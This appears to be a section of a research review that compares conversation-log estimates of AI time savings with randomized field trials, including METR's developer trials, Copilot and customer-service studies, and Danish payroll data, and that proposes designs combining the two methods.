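METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which all participants used AI and were randomly assigned a model. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This figure compares one model with another rather than AI with no AI, and it comes from a single task on which progress is easy to measure.

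Other recent trials also assigned the tasks, and their results varied by task. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond the apprentices' training. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a trial with 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at all three tasks but lowered the quality of their work on the one that involved acquiring knowledge, so measuring only time saved would have counted that task as a gain.

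In Anthropic's own trial, 52 software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only marginally faster than those who coded by hand, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. On a quiz about the library afterward, the engineers with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

The most striking contrast with the log estimates comes from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The tasks took about two hours on average. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

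The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 1.6 hours with it, but the measured time was about 2.4 hours. Their estimate implies a time savings factor of 1.25, which is about 1.5 times the measured factor of 0.84.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives some possible reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. The agent they used also had limited capabilities, and they worked with it interactively instead of letting it run on its own.

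The gap between believed and measured time savings is a reason for caution about surveys in which people estimate their own savings. In a pilot for academic scientists using ChatGPT, participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). If they overestimated by as much as METR's developers did, the work would have taken only about 1.3 times as long. The scientists may have estimated more accurately, but the survey alone can't show whether they did.

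METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were in wider use. It included 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

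A negative number means AI saved time. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Becker and colleagues think developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

Their main reason is selection. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

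A trial can understate AI's average time saving if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose they have 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 75% on the other 20. The average saving is 19%. If the developers keep 15 of the 20 tasks with large savings out of the trial, the average for the remaining 85 is only about 9%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for those 85, but they are all tasks that developers are willing to do without AI.

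Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they bias the comparison between working with and without AI. Some of METR's developers were less likely to complete a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Suppose there are 50 tasks in each group. With AI, developers finish all 50 in an average of two hours. Without AI, they finish 45, also in an average of two hours, and give up on five that would have taken ten hours each. The finished tasks show no time saved, but with the other five included, the average without AI would be 2.8 hours and the saving 29%. Researchers can calculate a worst case for success rates but not for time saved, because an abandoned task could have taken any number of hours.

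METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the gains. The first trial may also have understated the gains because developers did one task at a time. METR later found that its own staff had higher time savings factors when they ran several agents at once.

### Larger trials of earlier tools

Companies have run much larger trials, mostly with older tools. Cui and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The same paper reports that access raised weekly pull requests by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers accounted for most of the gain,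 while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or none.

The tools in these trials completed lines of code or answered questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier experiments it reviews as tests of this first generation of tools. Trials of coding tools also had mixed results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite some field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant rise.

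The largest trial in office work, by Dillon and colleagues, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email and document software. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 organizations. Active users spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers did not detect a broader change in how people divided their time, according to Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026).

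*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) studied similar software without random assignment and reported more favorable results. It used activity records from Microsoft's office applications at several large companies. Among people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, adoption was associated with 21.2% more actions in applications such as Word and 7.1% more in communication tools. Comparing each person's activity before and after adoption controls for lasting differences between people, but it doesn't rule out that someone started using the assistant heavily because they had a long report to write. An extra action in Word also isn't necessarily extra work done.

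The best-known study of AI in customer service falls between these two designs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour with the assistant, and novices resolved 34% more. The order of introduction was not random, so the result depends on the assumption that the early and late groups would have followed similar trends without the assistant. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 era, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current tools.

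### Log studies and trials compared

| | Log study | Randomized field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Usually time saved on the sampled conversations, relative to an imagined professional | Average effect of access to AI on the people or tasks in the trial |
| Tasks | Whatever users bring to one company's product | Tasks that participants submit, researchers set or employers assign |
| Counterfactual | A model's guess | The group without AI, or with less of it or an older model |
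| Outcome | What the transcript shows | Anything researchers can measure, such as hours, merged code or papers |
| Scale | Often 100,000 conversations or more | From 16 people to about 7,000 in the trials above |
| Speed | Researchers can repeat it for each new model | Weeks to months, during which the models may change |
| Main bias | Unseen work and favorable tasks make gains look too large | People and tasks with the most to gain stay out, which makes gains look too small |

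The biases in the last row run in opposite directions. A log estimate can serve as an upper bound on the true gain, and a trial result as a lower bound, only if both cover the same people and tasks, which they seldom do. Trials can also overstate gains, for instance when researchers choose a task that suits the AI.

### Why logs show 80% and trials show less

When Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that Claude cuts the time for a task by about 80%, it acknowledged that earlier trials had found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and even an increase in time. It suggested that its estimate was higher because its method misses work outside the conversation and because the trials tested older models. Several other differences between the estimate and the trials also matter.

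The first problem is that these percentages don't all measure time. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%, less time on each. The 14% from customer service similarly becomes 12% less time. These conversions widen the gap slightly.

The share of work that AI affects narrows it a great deal. The log estimate covers only tasks that people brought to Claude, but the 26% covers everything the developers did. If coding and other work have to grow together, making 26% of the old workload five times as fast raises total output by

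1 / (0.26/5 + 0.74) ≈ 1.26

An 80% saving and a 26% gain in output can therefore both be correct. A smaller share is enough if the two kinds of work substitute for each other more easily. METR (2026) uses a formula for this in an analysis of AI researchers:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the gain in total output, β the share of time that coding took before AI, g the speedup on coding, and σ the elasticity of substitution. The formula assumes that people divide their time optimally both before and after getting AI. With a fivefold speedup, coding would need to have taken about 20% of work time before AI to produce a 26% gain if σ is 0.5, and about 14% if σ approaches 1.

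This arithmetic shows that the figures are compatible, but they could still be wrong. It also doesn't explain METR's 2025 result, because METR timed individual tasks. If AI had saved 80% of the time on most of the tasks where developers could use it, the saving would have appeared in the measured times.

Trials have measured some of the work that conversation logs don't show. Developers in METR's trial spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code, or about 13 minutes of a 2.4-hour task. The extra work can also fall on other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms to compare software companies that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents raised the lines of code written by 30%, but code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. There was no significant rise in the number of finished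 work items, and the results rule out a rise above 12%.

Unseen work would have to be substantial to explain the whole gap. Claude's average task would take 84 minutes without AI and about 17 with it. For the true saving to be 21%, the user would have to spend another 50 minutes on the task after the conversation. That much extra work is plausible for a financial model but not for a recipe or a short email.

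Some evidence suggests that people can tell which tasks AI will do well. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI. The developers made these predictions before random assignment determined whether they could use AI, so the results did not influence them. Twelve percent is far below 80%, but the developers had already held back many of the tasks with the most to gain, and nobody has measured how much time AI would have saved on those.

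Some specialist users are faster than the professional whose time Claude estimates, so log estimates may overstate the time they save. The developers in METR's second trial had a median of 10 years' experience. Trials have measured larger gains for junior developers and novice support agents than for their more experienced colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation.

**Extra work of little value.** Most evidence that people use AI for extra work of little value comes from their own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. In METR's trials, developers listed their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so a tool that somebody builds only because AI makes it easy wouldn't count as time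 saved. But a trial can understate AI's benefit if developers use it to do extra work within a task, such as writing more tests and documentation, because the trial counts the additional time but not the additional quality.

The use of older models is a plausible but mostly untested explanation. The change from +19% to −18% among METR's returning developers supports it weakly, because only ten of them returned and many other things changed between the trials. METR's fixed-task pilot is better evidence that the model matters, because participants were randomly assigned to use the newer one. However, it doesn't show how much the older trials' results would change if someone repeated them today.

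Errors in Claude's time estimates could also contribute, since it tended to overestimate the length of software jobs.

For the large company trials, the share of work is probably the most important explanation, because it can produce the gap even if nobody made a mistake. For METR's first trial, the developers' experience and the weaker tools seem more likely explanations. Estimating each cause's contribution more precisely would require measuring all of them in the same group of people, which no published study appears to have done.

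### Danish records

Economists can also look for AI's effect on a worker's whole job. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark, where researchers can use records of people's hours and pay. They found that AI chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time and had no significant effect on hours or pay, as reported in Rowe's *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay* (2025).

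A saving of 3% across the whole job is compatible with a saving of 80% on some tasks. In Denmark's standard 37-hour week, 3% is about 67 minutes. An 80% saving on one average Claude task, which would take 1.4 hours without AI, is also about 67 minutes. The Danish result would therefore fit the log estimate if workers used AI for one such task a week, but it would fit much smaller savings on more tasks equally well.

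The study is a useful check on claims that AI had already transformed pay or employment, but it was not randomized, and it predates the agents of 2026. Hours and pay are also slow to respond. Someone who finishes a report early may do other work or take a longer break, and neither would appear in payroll records. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas offers a further working hypothesis for why gains in experiments don't appear in broader statistics. Experiments usually involve narrow tasks, and researchers prompt the participants to use AI and often train them. Ordinary workers may get neither.

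### Designs that combine logs and trials

The most direct test of a log method is to run it inside a trial. Researchers would randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, keep the transcripts, and have a model estimate how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. Because assignment is random, they could then compare the model's average estimate with the average time for the tasks done without AI.

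The same trial could show where an error comes from. Suppose the model estimates that the tasks would take an average of three hours without AI, and the transcripts show 20 minutes of work with it. The log method gives a factor of 9. But the group without AI takes two hours on average, and the group with AI takes 96 minutes once the researchers count all the work outside the transcript. The measured factor is 1.25. The two are related by

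9 = 1.25 × (3/2) × (96/20)

The unseen work made the factor 4.8 times too high. The model's overestimate made it 1.5 times too high, and a better grader would fix only this smaller error.

No published study seems to compare a factor calculated from transcripts with the effect measured in the same trial. METR listed this kind of validation as possible follow-up work in February 2026. Its later pilot with Anthropic Insights did part of it by comparing Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study.

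Customer service would be a good place to compare log estimates with trial results, because the company logs conversations whether or not the worker has AI. Alibaba has run two suitable trials. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the first, in early 2024, when the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 new service agents an assistant that suggested replies. The company's usual algorithm matched customers to agents, so agents could not hold back difficult cases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers the second, in August 2024, which produced 680,676 chats. In that trial, 302 of 647 workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats. A model could use the chats with AI to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, and researchers could check that estimate against the control group's chats.

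Other researchers have randomized access to AI and kept the transcripts to find out why a result occurred. Bean and colleagues did this for medical advice, and OpenAI and MIT did it for loneliness. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) went back to the transcripts of an earlier laboratory trial and found that the models had often given participants incorrect advice. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025) also measured an outcome outside the session. It randomly assigned 2,234 people to teams with or without AI, then tested the teams' advertisements in the field.

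Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned, not about everything in the transcripts. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game using either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students randomly assigned the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their code less well. The transcripts also showed that students who pasted in prompts or automatically accepted edits tended to understand less, but they chose those habits themselves and might have understood less anyway.

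Randomized encouragement is another option for studying people who refuse to work without AI. Everyone keeps access, but researchers randomly choose who gets training, reminders or a discount. They then divide the difference in results between the groups by the difference in use, as in the earlier example. The resulting estimate is noisy. If reminders raise use by 10 percentage points, a 20% gain for the people they persuade appears as a 2% difference between the groups, which takes about 100 times as many people to detect as a 20% difference.

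The study in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a randomized field trial. A medical-device company had required about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. It then lowered the target to 100, at different times in different branches. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the drop consisted of repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Under the higher target, 31% of all queries had been repeated or off-task, so the number of queries was a poor measure of useful work. However, the company did not randomize the order of the branches, and a randomized study that also estimates time saved from the logs has yet to appear.

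Trials are easiest to run with fixed tasks, which several of those above used. Participants can't hold tasks back, and researchers can grade every result by the same standard. In METR's version, nobody has to work without AI, either. But a task such as speeding up a script may have little in common with what people bring to an assistant.

Researchers could reduce that problem by basing the tasks on logs. They could sample topics in proportion to how often they appear, write new tasks that reveal nothing about the original users, and pay people to do those tasks with and without AI. A published list of topics and their frequencies would be enough to start, although a short topic description leaves out much of what makes a real request difficult.
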